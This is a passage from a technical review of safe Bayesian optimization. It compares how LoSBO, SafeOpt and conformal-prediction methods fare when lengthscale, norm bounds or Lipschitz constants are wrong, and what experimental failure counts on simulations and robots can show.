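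The main objection to LoSBO is that the user must know L. Tokmak and colleagues consider estimating L about as difficult as estimating the norm. The two-function argument also applies to L, since safe measurements cannot reveal a steeper slope further out. Fiedler and colleagues accept that users must judge L and E case by case. Unlike a norm bound, L is at least something an engineer can interpret, as the fastest rate at which performance changes with a setting.

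A correct L may still be too large to be useful. In the system with the multiplier a, let the score be minus the distance after 50,000 steps, and let h = −1. Between a = 0.9999 and a = 1.0001 the score falls from −0.007 to −148, so L must be at least 740,000. A measurement at 0.9999 then certifies values of a only up to 1.3 millionths higher, although values up to 100 millionths higher are safe. Tokmak and colleagues reduce such excess caution in their own method by estimating separate norms for small cubes around the measured inputs, so that a steep region elsewhere doesn't widen every interval.

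### Holding violations to a target rate

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents a method that needs neither L nor a valid pair but allows some unsafe evaluations. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that correct a model's error bars using its observed errors. The user chooses a number of evaluations T and a target rate α. The method still certifies an input as safe when μ − βσ ≥ h, but it adjusts β so that at most αT evaluations are unsafe, whatever the true function and the assumed lengthscale. It keeps a running score Δ of how far violations exceed the target.

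1. Evaluate f at a certified input and set err_t = 1 if the result is unsafe, and 0 otherwise.
2. Update the score to Δ_{t+1} = Δ_t + η(err_t − α′), where η is a step size and α′ is an internal target close to α.
3. Choose β so that a standard normal variable lies between −β and β with probability Δ_{t+1}. A score of 0.95 gives β = 1.96, and a score of 0 or less gives β = 0. At a score of 1 or more β is infinite, so only the seeds remain certified.

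The internal target is

$$\alpha' = \frac{1}{T-1}\left(T\alpha - 1 - \frac{1-\Delta_1}{\eta}\right)$$

with a starting score Δ₁ below 1. The proof rests on a ceiling for the score. Once it reaches 1, the algorithm evaluates only seeds, which are safe, so the score cannot rise further. A violation can therefore occur only when the score is below 1, and the score never exceeds 1 + η(1 − α′). Adding up all the updates shows that the number of violations is α′T + (Δ_{T+1} − Δ₁)/η. Inserting the ceiling for Δ_{T+1} gives at most αT.

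For example, let T = 50, α = 0.1, η = 2 and Δ₁ = 0, which allows five violations and gives α′ = 0.071. If the first evaluation is unsafe, the score jumps to 1.86 and the algorithm returns to the seeds for the next seven rounds. β is 1.47 in round 9 and 1.07 in round 10, and it keeps falling until another violation occurs. A bad lengthscale can therefore cause many of the allowed violations and leave the algorithm repeating its seeds, but it can't push the number of violations above the bound.

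Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for every α above zero, but the proof needs α′ to be nonnegative. Otherwise, the score would keep rising even while the algorithm evaluates only seeds. A nonnegative α′ requires αT to be greater than 1, so the budget always allows at least one unsafe evaluation. With 20 evaluations, η = 2 and Δ₁ = 0, the smallest target rate the proof covers is 7.5%.

The method also assumes a known safe seed and error-free feedback on whether each evaluation was safe. A second version allows noisy feedback if the noise is independent between rounds and the user knows a bound on how often large errors occur. It raises the safety threshold and counts every measurement below it as a violation. The target rate then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For Gaussian noise, T = 25 and δ = 0.1, it raises the threshold by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise.

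The violation rate is an average, like regret, but its guarantee holds for a finite T that the user chooses. The guarantee limits the number of unsafe evaluations but not their severity, so a value just below h counts the same as a crash. Fiedler and colleagues consider a few crashes acceptable for a robot that can fall without damage, because tolerating them allows bolder exploration. A limit that always allows at least one unsafe evaluation is too high when a single one could injure a patient or destroy the machine.

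## Optimization experiments with adapted lengthscales

In the experiments on A-GP-UCB and LB-GP-UCB, the algorithms can evaluate any input, and a poor choice only increases regret. Besides cumulative regret, the papers report simple regret, which is the gap between the maximum and the best value found so far. A search that finds a good input and then keeps trying bad ones has low simple regret and high cumulative regret.

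### A-GP-UCB against estimated lengthscales

Berkenkamp and colleagues first tested the methods on their almost linear function with one bump. They ran each method from ten random initializations of two measurements. One comparison method averaged over many lengthscales drawn from the posterior distribution. It overestimated the lengthscale about twofold and stayed at the lower local maximum, so its cumulative regret grew linearly.

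A-GP-UCB, combined with MAP estimation, also began with lengthscales that were too long. It shortened them until it found the bump, almost as quickly as GP-UCB with the correct lengthscale. It then kept exploring, so its cumulative regret was higher than GP-UCB's, though still sublinear. The reference curve p(t) = t^0.9 determined how quickly it shortened the lengthscales. This curve allows the estimated regret to average 0.63 per evaluation after 100 evaluations and 0.50 after 1,000.

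The experiment also included a variant of Wang and de Freitas's method with no lower limit on the lengthscale. In each round, it shortened the lengthscale just enough to keep σ at least 0.1 at the chosen input. It found good inputs quickly but never settled on them, and its cumulative regret grew linearly, as the theory predicts.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the lengthscale. A-GP-UCB used the theoretical confidence multiplier β, which grows during the run, while the baselines used a constant β, as is common in practice. Some of A-GP-UCB's extra exploration may therefore come from a larger β.

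A second experiment tested the norm bound. Berkenkamp and colleagues generated functions with norm 4 for lengthscale θ* = 0.1 and gave GP-UCB the correct lengthscale but a norm bound B of 0.25. GP-UCB failed to converge, so an error in B alone can keep the search from converging. A-GP-UCB started with the same norm bound and a lengthscale of 1, ten times too long, and still came close to the optimum. This is partly because of how it divides the adjustment between g and b. In one dimension, b has risen to 1.9 by the time g reaches 10, which makes the norm bound 0.25 × 10 × 1.9 = 4.75, just above the true norm.

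The third task was to tune a logistic regression on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The four inputs were the learning rate, regularization strength, batch size and dropout rate. Across five runs, all methods quickly found nearly optimal settings, so adaptation brought no visible gain. MAP estimation correctly identified that the last two inputs hardly mattered. A-GP-UCB kept exploring after the others had converged. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that this extra exploration gives more confidence that no better setting exists.

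Berkenkamp and colleagues also offer indirect evidence from Calandra and colleagues' earlier comparison of optimization methods on a walking robot, in which GP-UCB with a slowly growing β did best. They conjecture that the growth in β freed the lengthscale estimate from a poor local optimum, but they did not test this.

### LB-GP-UCB on four tasks

Ziomek and colleagues compared LB-GP-UCB with A-GP-UCB, maximum likelihood and a sampling-based estimate. All four methods chose inputs by the upper confidence bound and used a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and one lengthscale for all dimensions. LB-GP-UCB and A-GP-UCB took θ₀ from a maximum likelihood fit to the initial measurements and did not refit it.

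| Task | Inputs | Runs | Initial measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump function | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| Michalewicz function | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| AGNP (nanoparticle synthesis) | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| CrossedBarrel (mechanical design) | 4 | 10 | 10 |

On the bump function, maximum likelihood and sampling often settled on lengthscales that were too long and got stuck. Both adaptive methods, A-GP-UCB and LB-GP-UCB, quickly found the maximum, but A-GP-UCB's cumulative regret then grew faster. Maximum likelihood and sampling also got stuck on the two materials tasks, AGNP and CrossedBarrel, where good designs occupy a tiny part of the input space. A-GP-UCB quickly found good designs on AGNP but struggled on CrossedBarrel, and LB-GP-UCB did well on both.

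The Michalewicz function is a synthetic test function whose smoothness varies across its domain. To estimate a suitable lengthscale, Ziomek and colleagues sampled 10,000 random inputs and fitted a lengthscale to the 100 with the highest values. LB-GP-UCB mostly chose lengthscales near this estimate. Maximum likelihood chose longer ones and A-GP-UCB shorter ones, and both had higher regret than LB-GP-UCB. The estimate describes the function near its maximum, where the function is least smooth. That makes it a sensible target for an optimizer, but a likelihood fit to 100 points does not establish a valid pair.

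LB-GP-UCB achieves its advantage with little extra computing time. A run on the Michalewicz function took about three minutes, roughly the same as A-GP-UCB, whereas the sampling method took almost an hour.

### A growth function outside the theory

Both adaptive methods used the growth function g(t) = max{t₀, √t}, which grows too fast for A-GP-UCB's regret bound to be sublinear. Ziomek and colleagues note in an appendix that this bound is trivial unless b·g^d grows more slowly than √(TB).

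LB-GP-UCB's regret bound allows this schedule, but it is a multiple of the bound for the best lengthscale, which can itself be useless. For ν = 5/2 in five dimensions, even the tighter information-gain bound in the paper grows like √T, so the regret bound for the best lengthscale grows at least like T. Neither algorithm therefore has a useful guarantee on Michalewicz and AGNP. On CrossedBarrel, which has four inputs, the bound for the best lengthscale is barely sublinear, growing like T^0.94.

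The constant t₀ may matter more than √t on the bump function. Ziomek and colleagues chose t₀ so that LB-GP-UCB would start with at least five candidate lengthscales. In one dimension the candidates are a factor of e apart, so t₀ must be at least e⁴ ≈ 55. If A-GP-UCB uses the shared growth function exactly as written, it starts with a lengthscale of at most θ₀/55 (0.018 or less if θ₀ was 1). Since √t does not exceed 55 until about 3,000 evaluations, the lengthscale would stay fixed in any shorter run. Some of the over-exploration on this task would then come from the starting value rather than from continued shrinking. In five dimensions the candidates are closer together and t₀ need only be about 2.2, so the problem largely disappears.

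Ziomek and colleagues also varied the schedule on the Michalewicz function, using powers of t with exponents 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. All three are outside A-GP-UCB's admissible range. After 250 evaluations, A-GP-UCB's results depended strongly on the exponent, while LB-GP-UCB chose similar lengthscales and found good values with all three exponents. The table compares these schedules with ln t, an admissible choice for the squared-exponential kernel.

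| Growth function | Value after 250 evaluations | Factor on the information-gain bound, d = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| t^0.25 | 4.0 | 990 |
| ln t | 5.5 | 5,100 |
| t^0.5 | 15.8 | 990,000 |
| t^0.75 | 62.9 | 980 million |

Over 250 evaluations, t^0.25 shrinks the lengthscale less than ln t does, although only ln t meets the asymptotic condition. Violating that condition therefore does not by itself make the ablation unfair to A-GP-UCB. The main comparison is less favourable to A-GP-UCB, because after 250 evaluations √t has shrunk the lengthscale almost three times as much as ln t would have. The main comparison also omits two practices that Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend, setting the pace of shrinkage from the data and updating the lengthscale estimate during the run. The experiments are good evidence that LB-GP-UCB is less sensitive to a fast schedule, but they do not show how it compares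 with A-GP-UCB when those recommendations are followed.

### Longer lengthscales in high dimensions

Results from problems with many inputs suggest the opposite. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2026) credits Hvarfner and colleagues (2024) and Xu and colleagues (2025) with the breakthrough of making the lengthscale grow in proportion to √d. With this change, standard expected improvement with a squared-exponential kernel became competitive on problems with up to about 6,000 inputs. It needed as few as 1,000 evaluations and outperformed methods designed for high dimensions.

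The lengthscale θ is scaled with √d because random inputs are farther apart in higher dimensions. The mean squared distance between two random points in the unit cube is d/6. With θ = 0.5, two points at this typical distance have a correlation of 0.14 in six dimensions and 2 × 10⁻⁹ in 60. In 60 dimensions, almost every pair of random points is about this far apart, so a measurement gives almost no information about most of the cube, and the model gives the search no basis for choosing among distant inputs. Scaling θ with √d raises it to 1.58 in 60 dimensions and restores the correlation to 0.14.

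Doumont and colleagues replaced the usual kernel with a linear one, the extreme case of smoothness. The plain linear kernel performed very poorly because a linear model always sends the search to the boundary of the cube. After they mapped the inputs onto a sphere, it matched or exceeded the best existing methods on tasks with 60 to more than 6,000 input variables. Hardly any of the true functions can be linear in the mapped inputs, so in the terms used here the model has no valid norm bound, but it still helps to choose good inputs. Doumont and colleagues suggest this is because the number of evaluations is often about the same as the number of input variables, which is barely enough to fit a linear model.

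The same evidence shaped the advice in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review of 110 studies on real hardware. The review calls shrinking the lengthscale promising in theory but impractical for high-dimensional problems, where it notes that favouring longer lengthscales has worked well. For general use it recommends MAP estimation, with a separate lengthscale for each input and a prior that keeps the estimates within realistic ranges. Maximum likelihood can go badly wrong with few measurements, and a fixed lengthscale is hard to choose in advance. The review presents these recommendations as a starting point, because nobody has yet compared the options systematically on control problems.

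Long lengthscales probably do not fully explain success on hard problems. In *Local Entropy Search over Descent Sequences for Bayesian Optimization*, Stenger, Lindicke and colleagues (2025) consider the choice of lengthscale mostly separate from the choice between local and global search. They report that local search, which only tries to improve on a starting point, does better than global search on complex, higher-dimensional tasks.

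### How both findings can hold

Shortening and lengthening both helped because they corrected opposite errors. On the bump function, the estimated lengthscale was too long for a feature that the measurements had missed. In 60 dimensions, a lengthscale suited to six dimensions was so short that measurements were almost uninformative. A lengthscale of 1.58 there is longer than the side of the cube but only half the typical distance between two inputs.

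The number of evaluations also matters. At θ = 0.1, the unit interval contains about ten patches one lengthscale wide, and 100 evaluations can cover each one several times. In 60 dimensions, halving the lengthscale multiplies the number of patches by 2⁶⁰, about 10¹⁸. No search can cover them all, so the extra exploration is very unlikely to find a hidden bump and leaves fewer evaluations for improving on the best input so far.

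Success also means something different in the two settings. Berkenkamp and colleagues know where the maximum of their test function is, so they can tell when a search has missed it. On a task with thousands of inputs, a method does well if it finds better values than its competitors, even if they all miss a much higher peak. Doumont and colleagues accept that finding the global maximum is nearly impossible with so few evaluations. Their results therefore don't contradict the theorem that a lengthscale must eventually shrink to guarantee finding the maximum.

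Controller tuning usually lies between these extremes, with fewer than ten parameters according to the review. The five-dimensional Michalewicz task is closer to controller tuning than either the bump function or a problem with 6,000 inputs. On that task, the longer lengthscales from maximum likelihood and the shorter ones from A-GP-UCB both did worse than those in between. Ziomek and colleagues did not include a baseline whose lengthscale grows with √d, so it is unclear how much of LB-GP-UCB's advantage this simple rule would match.

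### What regret leaves out

None of these results measures how many evaluations would have been unsafe. Suppose the maximum is 1, the safety threshold h is 0, and two searches each make 100 evaluations. The first obtains 0.6 every time, while the second obtains 1 in 80 evaluations and −1 in the other 20. Both have a cumulative regret of 40, but only the second makes unsafe evaluations, 20 in total. The second even has lower simple regret, because it has found the maximum.

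Berkenkamp and colleagues also begin their experiments by evaluating 2^d random inputs (16 on the MNIST task), which safe exploration rules out. The review recommends d + 4 initial evaluations, except where exploration must be safe. It treats safe optimization as a separate problem, and its advice on lengthscales is for problems without constraints.

Applying that advice to a safety test could be dangerous. With a measured value of 1, β = 2 and h = 0, a single measurement certifies inputs up to 0.24 away when θ = 0.5 and up to 0.75 away when θ = 1.58. The larger distance is three quarters of the full range of any single input. If the function falls sharply within that distance, the test would certify unsafe inputs.

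## Unsafe evaluations in simulations and on real systems

Few experiments count unsafe evaluations, and most of these use artificial functions so that the experimenter knows the true value at every input. The most informative are by Fiedler and colleagues, who change one factor at a time and repeat each run 10,000 times with new noise.

### One wrong ingredient at a time

The simulations used 100 random functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with norm 10 in the squared-exponential space for θ = 0.14. SafeOpt received the correct kernel, lengthscale, and noise variance, and a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope of the function. Only the multiplier β was wrong. It was set to 2, the usual choice in practice, although the theorem requires at least 10 for a function of norm 10. The safety threshold was 0.2 standard deviations below the function's mean value. If the values followed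 a normal distribution, about 42% of the inputs would be unsafe.

SafeOpt made an unsafe evaluation in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one function. This function was chosen because SafeOpt did badly on it, and it is the worst of the hundred. Averaged over all hundred functions, 3.95% of runs included an unsafe evaluation.

They then replaced β = 2 with a multiplier computed from the norm bound B and the measurements taken so far, and called the result Real-β-SafeOpt. With the correct bound, B = 10, none of the million runs failed. With B = 2.5, 1,338 of 10,000 runs failed on the same bad function. The table gives the results over all functions. In runs that "never started", the algorithm presumably certified nothing beyond its starting points. Final performance is the value at the recommended input, on a scale where 0% is the threshold and 100% the maximum.

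| Algorithm and setting | Never started | Runs with an unsafe evaluation | Same, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO, β = 2 | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

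With a valid multiplier, computed from the correct norm bound, almost a third of the runs never started, and doubling the bound raised that to two thirds. LoSBO, which certifies inputs as safe using only measurements and a Lipschitz constant, avoided both problems, but it was given a nearly exact constant, which a real user might not have.

The noise term in the multiplier β reduces the effect of an error in B. With the bad function's noise standard deviation of 0.1, the formula gives β ≈ 6.2 after one measurement for B = 2.5, and 13.7 for B = 10. So on that function, a multiplier of 2 failed in 29% of runs, and one starting at about 6 still failed in 13%.

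A separate test shows how unevenly the failures fall. The authors fitted the model to 100 random measurements of each function, again with β = 2 and the correct kernel, and checked whether the error band contained the whole function. It failed to in 27% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. A rate with a mean of 27% cannot have a standard deviation above 45 points, and it reaches that only if every function fails either always or never. Most of the functions must therefore have been close to one extreme or the other. (The description of this test is not quite settled. In the preprint, Fiedler and colleagues check the band from −2 to 2 with data only from 0 to 1, which includes a lot of extrapolation. The published version gives 0 to 1 for both, with identical results.)

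A band that misses the function somewhere causes an unsafe evaluation only if the function lies below the band, close to the threshold, at an input the algorithm then chooses. This is probably why 27% of the bands failed but only 4% of the SafeOpt runs did, though the two tests also used different data.

### A lengthscale four times too long

To test a misspecified lengthscale, Fiedler and colleagues switched to Matérn kernels. They again generated 100 functions of norm 10 and ran each algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 evaluations per run. Each run started from one input drawn at random from the safe interval around the maximum. The noise was uniform between −0.01 and 0.01. The model's lengthscale was four times that of the kernel that generated the functions. Everything else was correct, including the Lipschitz constant and the norm for the true lengthscale.

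The paper reports unsafe evaluations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures, which appear in both the preprint and the published version, contradict each other because the average over all functions cannot exceed the rate for the worst one. Swapping the two numbers would remove the contradiction, but nothing in the paper confirms that they were swapped. Whichever figure is right, at least one function had a failure rate above 9%, where a valid pair would have guaranteed a rate of at most 1%.

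The text also does not name the algorithm where it gives these figures. It must be Real-β-SafeOpt, because LoSBO's safety guarantee held in every run. LoSBO's certificates do not depend on the lengthscale, and it had a correct Lipschitz constant and a noise bound of twice the true maximum. LoSBO also lost less performance than Real-β-SafeOpt when the lengthscale was too long.

The failures came from the wrong lengthscale, not from a careless choice of the multiplier β. With the paper's settings, β stayed between about 10.4 and 11.0 throughout the 20 evaluations, which would have been enough with the right lengthscale. But increasing the lengthscale θ changes the function's norm. For a single Matérn bump with ν = 3/2, a fourfold overestimate multiplies the norm by 3.03, so a bump of norm 10 would need B ≈ 30, and the pair (4θ*, 10) is invalid. A sum of several bumps may need a larger or smaller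 increase in B, depending on how much fine detail it has, so the error is likely to cause failures for only some functions.

The correct Lipschitz constant did not prevent the failures either, because SafeOpt can start a step from a point where the model's lower bound is too high.

### Too short, or the wrong kernel

In the opposite test, with a lengthscale one fifth of the true one, both algorithms lost more performance than they did when the lengthscale was too long. LoSBO's loss can't come from the certificates, so it must come from poor choices among certified inputs.

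The paper doesn't report how many evaluations were unsafe in this test. The norm bound stayed at 10, and for a single Matérn bump, shortening the lengthscale fivefold raises the norm by a factor of 1.78. The pair of lengthscale and norm bound was therefore probably invalid for many of the functions here too. But the error bars were much wider, so there were probably few unsafe evaluations or none.

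A third test used the correct lengthscale but the wrong kernel. The functions came from the Matérn space with ν = 3/2, while the model used the squared-exponential kernel. Performance looked essentially the same as with the correct kernel. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the right lengthscale matters more than the right kernel.

That may be true for finding good inputs, but it is weak evidence about safety because the paper reports only performance here. In theory, using a squared-exponential kernel for a Matérn function is a worse mistake than using a Matérn kernel with too long a lengthscale. Functions in the squared-exponential space have derivatives of every order, and a Matérn bump with ν = 3/2 does not, so no norm bound is valid at any lengthscale. A Matérn model with a lengthscale four times too long can still be repaired with a large enough finite norm bound. The experiment could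 have measured whether 20 evaluations are enough for this difference to cause failures.

### A lengthscale taken from the Lipschitz constant

An invalid lengthscale did no harm in tests of LoS-GP-UCB, the version of LoSBO for continuous inputs. Fiedler and colleagues tested it on standard functions with two and six inputs and on the function exp(−4‖x‖²) with ten inputs. They measured each function's Lipschitz constant L on a fine grid and set the lengthscale θ of the squared-exponential model to 1/L. This is a natural rule because a function of norm 1 has slope at most 1/θ.

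For the ten-dimensional function, the rule gives a lengthscale that is too long. The function is a bump with θ* = 0.354 and a maximum slope L of 1.72, so 1/L is 0.583. This is 1.65 times θ*, and the norm of a bump becomes infinite at 1.41 times θ*. The ratio is the same for any squared-exponential bump of height 1, so the rule fails even for the simplest functions in the space.

LoS-GP-UCB stays safe because its certificates don't depend on the model. A user who copied the rule 1/L into the drone variant of SafeOpt would certify inputs with an invalid lengthscale.

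### A lengthscale three times too long, without a Lipschitz constant

Zhang and colleagues compared that variant with their conformal method, which adjusts β to keep the share of unsafe evaluations below a target. Their kernel is exp(−h·r²), where h is a bandwidth parameter, not the safety threshold, and a smaller h means a longer lengthscale. They tested the true value of h, 1/1.62 (lengthscale θ* = 0.9), and a wrong one, 1/14.58 (θ = 2.7).

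The safety function is a fixed sum of ten bumps between −9.6 and 9.6, with a reported norm of 1.69. An evaluation is unsafe if this function is negative there. The objective is a separate function, redrawn for each of 1,000 repetitions. The search starts at 0, where the safety function is 0.946.

With noiseless measurements, the correct lengthscale and a norm bound at or above the true norm, SafeOpt made no unsafe evaluations. When the lengthscale was three times too long, on average more than 30% of its first 25 evaluations were unsafe, or more than seven per run. The rate fell later in the run, probably because measurements inside the unsafe regions let the model predict where they were.

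A short calculation shows that the search can cross the safety boundary on its second step. The coefficients printed in the paper give 0.473 at the start, so they are doubled here to match the reported 0.946. The safety function becomes negative at 2.39. With β = 1.69 and θ = 2.7, the model certifies inputs up to 1.41 after the first measurement, all of which are safe. The function is still 0.90 at 1.41. Under the model's lengthscale, two similar values 1.41 apart suggest a flat function, so it then certifies inputs up to 3.00, where the true value is −0.45.

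With a target of at most 30% unsafe evaluations in a run of 50, the conformal method kept its average unsafe rate below the target throughout the run, although its guarantee covers only the end. It also found better inputs than SafeOpt, reaching 97.5% of the best objective value after 20 evaluations, while SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5% after 25. With a stricter target of 10% over 20 evaluations, the conformal method reached 84.5% of the best value with the right lengthscale and about 87.5% with the wrong one. So a lengthscale that is too long can help a method that has a budget for unsafe evaluations, since it lets the search move further before the budget runs out.

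### What more noise does

Zhang and colleagues also tested noisy measurements in 10,000 runs of 25 evaluations each. They gave SafeOpt a norm bound ten times the true norm. SafeOpt was safe at every noise level they tried when the lengthscale was correct. With the lengthscale of 2.7, it met its target of no unsafe evaluations in at least 90% of runs only when the noise variance was 0.1 or more.

The failures at lower noise levels are more important because a tenfold norm bound, which means a multiplier of at least 16.9, was still too small to prevent them. This agrees with the theory, which gives no finite norm bound for this kernel at three times θ*.

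Zhang and colleagues attribute SafeOpt's safety at high noise levels to noise making it more conservative. It may have been so conservative that it never left its starting input, in which case it would have been safe with any lengthscale. If the implementation followed the published formula, β was at least 19 at a noise variance of 0.1. SafeOpt would then have needed more than 40 measurements at the starting input to raise the lower bound there above zero, but it had only 25.

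### Unknown functions

On real data nobody knows the right lengthscale or norm, so a count of unsafe evaluations combines the effects of all the errors. Zhang and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film recommendation, counting a recommendation as unsafe if the user rated the film below 4 out of 5. They used existing ratings from ten users, a linear kernel (which has no lengthscale) and a guessed norm bound of 3. SafeOpt made some unsafe recommendations, although its target was zero. The conformal method kept the share of unsafe recommendations within each of its targets.

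The other application is a simulated chemical reactor with two inputs, temperature (140 to 200 °C) and pH (0 to 1). A setting is unsafe if the selectivity of the reaction is lower than its yield. The model had a single lengthscale of 1.2 and again a norm bound of 3. SafeOpt met its target only with noisy measurements, as in the synthetic test. If the inputs entered the kernel in these units, the lengthscale was 2% of the temperature range but longer than the whole pH range, so it could have been too short for temperature and too long for pH. The test can't distinguish the effect of such a lengthscale from that of a bad norm bound.

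The antenna study by Castell Blasco and Bouton varies the lengthscale. They built 15 simulated mobile networks from five city maps and three traffic levels. In each network, they tuned either the tilt or the beam width of an antenna for 60 evaluations from each of ten safe starting points. The safety function is the number of users with an acceptable signal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the safety threshold is 0.4. They used a lengthscale of 1, which they call a standard choice in the literature, and repeated the comparison with a lengthscale of 4 in an appendix.

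Their formula takes the square root of β = 2, so the multiplier in the convention used here is 1.41. With a prior mean of zero and a prior variance of 0.5, observing a noiseless safety value of 0.6 certifies inputs as safe up to 0.19 from the observed input if the lengthscale is 1, and up to 0.76 if it is 4.

However, the curves for the longer lengthscale show the best objective value found so far, which a search can improve by evaluating unsafe inputs. There is also no known θ* to compare with, so it is unclear whether 4 is too long, or whether 1 already is. In the simulation, the authors scaled each function by its true minimum and maximum, which would be unknown on a live network. This scaling fixes the size of the function relative to the prior and so makes a constant β less risky. They suggest using past network data or data from similar antennas to estimate the range in practice.

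The antenna-tuning method adds a further source of error. Before the search begins, it copies ten data points from the antenna whose behaviour correlates best with that of the new one. The model treats these points as less certain than real measurements, but it can still use them to certify regions as safe that nobody has measured on the new antenna. In one illustrated run, the copied points created three separate safe regions. When the data deliberately came from poorly correlated antennas, with average correlations of 0.39 and 0.15, the search was about as fast as without any copied data. This result provides little evidence about safety, and the paper leaves a minimum correlation for accepting another antenna's data to future work.

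### Why the failure rates differ

The two experiments with a known θ* seem to give inconsistent results. A fourfold error caused failures in about a tenth of Fiedler and colleagues' runs, while a threefold error made more than 30% of early evaluations unsafe in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

The gap arises partly because Fiedler and colleagues count runs with at least one unsafe evaluation, while Zhang and colleagues count individual evaluations. If each failed run in the Matérn test contained only one unsafe evaluation out of 20, a run rate of 12.57% would correspond to 0.6% of evaluations. The difference between the experiments would then be much larger than it looks, and the size of the lengthscale error cannot explain it, because the larger error led to a lower rate of unsafe evaluations.

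Differences in the kernels and the safety tests can explain the different results. With a Matérn kernel, the longer lengthscale roughly tripled the required norm bound, while with the squared-exponential kernel, no finite bound was sufficient. Real-β-SafeOpt also had a correct Lipschitz constant to limit its steps, which the variant used by Zhang and colleagues lacked.

Noise works in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues got their worst results with noiseless measurements, which an invalid model treats as exact. In the Matérn test, the real noise never exceeded 0.01, but the model assumed a standard deviation of 0.1. Overstating the noise made the error bars wider than necessary and must have prevented some failures.

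The number of unsafe evaluations also depends on the safety threshold. Zhang and colleagues' safety function has a high, broad top around the starting input and falls into an unsafe valley on each side, so the early measurements are misleading. If the threshold were below the function's minimum, the same wrong lengthscale would cause no unsafe evaluations. A finding that SafeOpt is robust to wrong settings is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the input space is unsafe and how steeply the function falls towards the threshold.

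All the failures attributed here to a wrong lengthscale occurred with lengthscales that were too long. Neither experiment includes a count of unsafe evaluations for a lengthscale that was too short. Both kept the lengthscale fixed during the run, so they give no failure rate for algorithms that re-estimate it from the data, as is common in Bayesian optimization, or shrink it on a schedule.

### Settings in robot studies

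Robotics researchers have mostly used a constant multiplier β. Fiedler and colleagues list β = 2 for Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause's quadrotor, β = 3 for Helwa and colleagues' tracking controller (2019) and for Baumann and colleagues' robot-learning algorithm GoSafe (2021), and β = 4 for GoSafe's successor by Sukhija and colleagues (2023). Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge reports that such algorithms work well in practice.

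Whether 2, 3 or 4 is enough depends on the norm of the performance function, measured in units of the prior standard deviation. If the norm is 1.5 and there is little noise, 2 is ample, but if the norm is 10, even 4 is less than half of what the theorem requires.

The constant β also can't be judged apart from the lengthscale, since halving the lengthscale restricts the search about as much as doubling β. If the quadrotor's performance varied more slowly than its assumed lengthscale of 0.05 implied, the short lengthscale made up for a small β. A good record with β = 2 and a conservative lengthscale would then be little evidence that β = 2 is safe with a lengthscale fitted to a few measurements, which can easily be several times longer.

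### What a clean record can show

A hardware experiment takes time and wears out the machine, so nobody repeats it 10,000 times. A short series of runs without a failure is compatible with a high failure rate. The middle column below gives the highest failure rate per run that a failure-free series cannot exclude at the 95% level, assuming independent runs. The last column gives the chance of a failure-free series if the true rate is 3.95%, the average that Fiedler and colleagues found for β = 2.

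| Runs without an unsafe evaluation | Failure rate not excluded | Chance of a clean record at 3.95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 89% |
| 10 | 26% | 67% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 30% |
| 299 | 1.0% | below 0.001% |

Confirming a typical guarantee of at most a 1% failure probability would take 299 runs without an unsafe evaluation. Thirty safe evaluations within one run are not thirty independent trials, because they share a starting point, a function and a model, so a wrong lengthscale affects all of them.

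Repeating the experiment on the same robot has a similar limit. In the simulations, some functions hardly ever led to unsafe evaluations and others often did. Many runs without an unsafe evaluation are good evidence about that robot with those settings, but a different controller or task is a new function, and it may be one that often leads to them. Even on Fiedler and colleagues' worst function for β = 2, three runs in a row would all be free of unsafe evaluations 36% of the time.

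How the settings were chosen also matters. If engineers try several values of β or θ and keep those that caused no accident, the final runs look safe because the accidents happened during tuning. Fiedler and colleagues regard the result of such tuning as a different algorithm, and such tuning is impossible when even one failure is unacceptable. A search that stalls can also have no unsafe evaluations. With B = 20, none of their runs failed, but two thirds never started, so a count of unsafe evaluations means little without some measure of how far the certified set grew.

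On real hardware, the number of unsafe evaluations is uncertain because noise can cause false alarms or hide unsafe settings. A crash is unmistakable, but the safety threshold is usually set well below the point where one would occur.

In the preprint, Fiedler and colleagues conclude from the practical successes and their own failure counts that SafeOpt, as people use it, yields "cautious" behaviour but does not enforce a hard constraint. Both kinds of evidence fit this conclusion, because a method that fails in 4% of runs on average will look safe in most laboratories that try it a few times.
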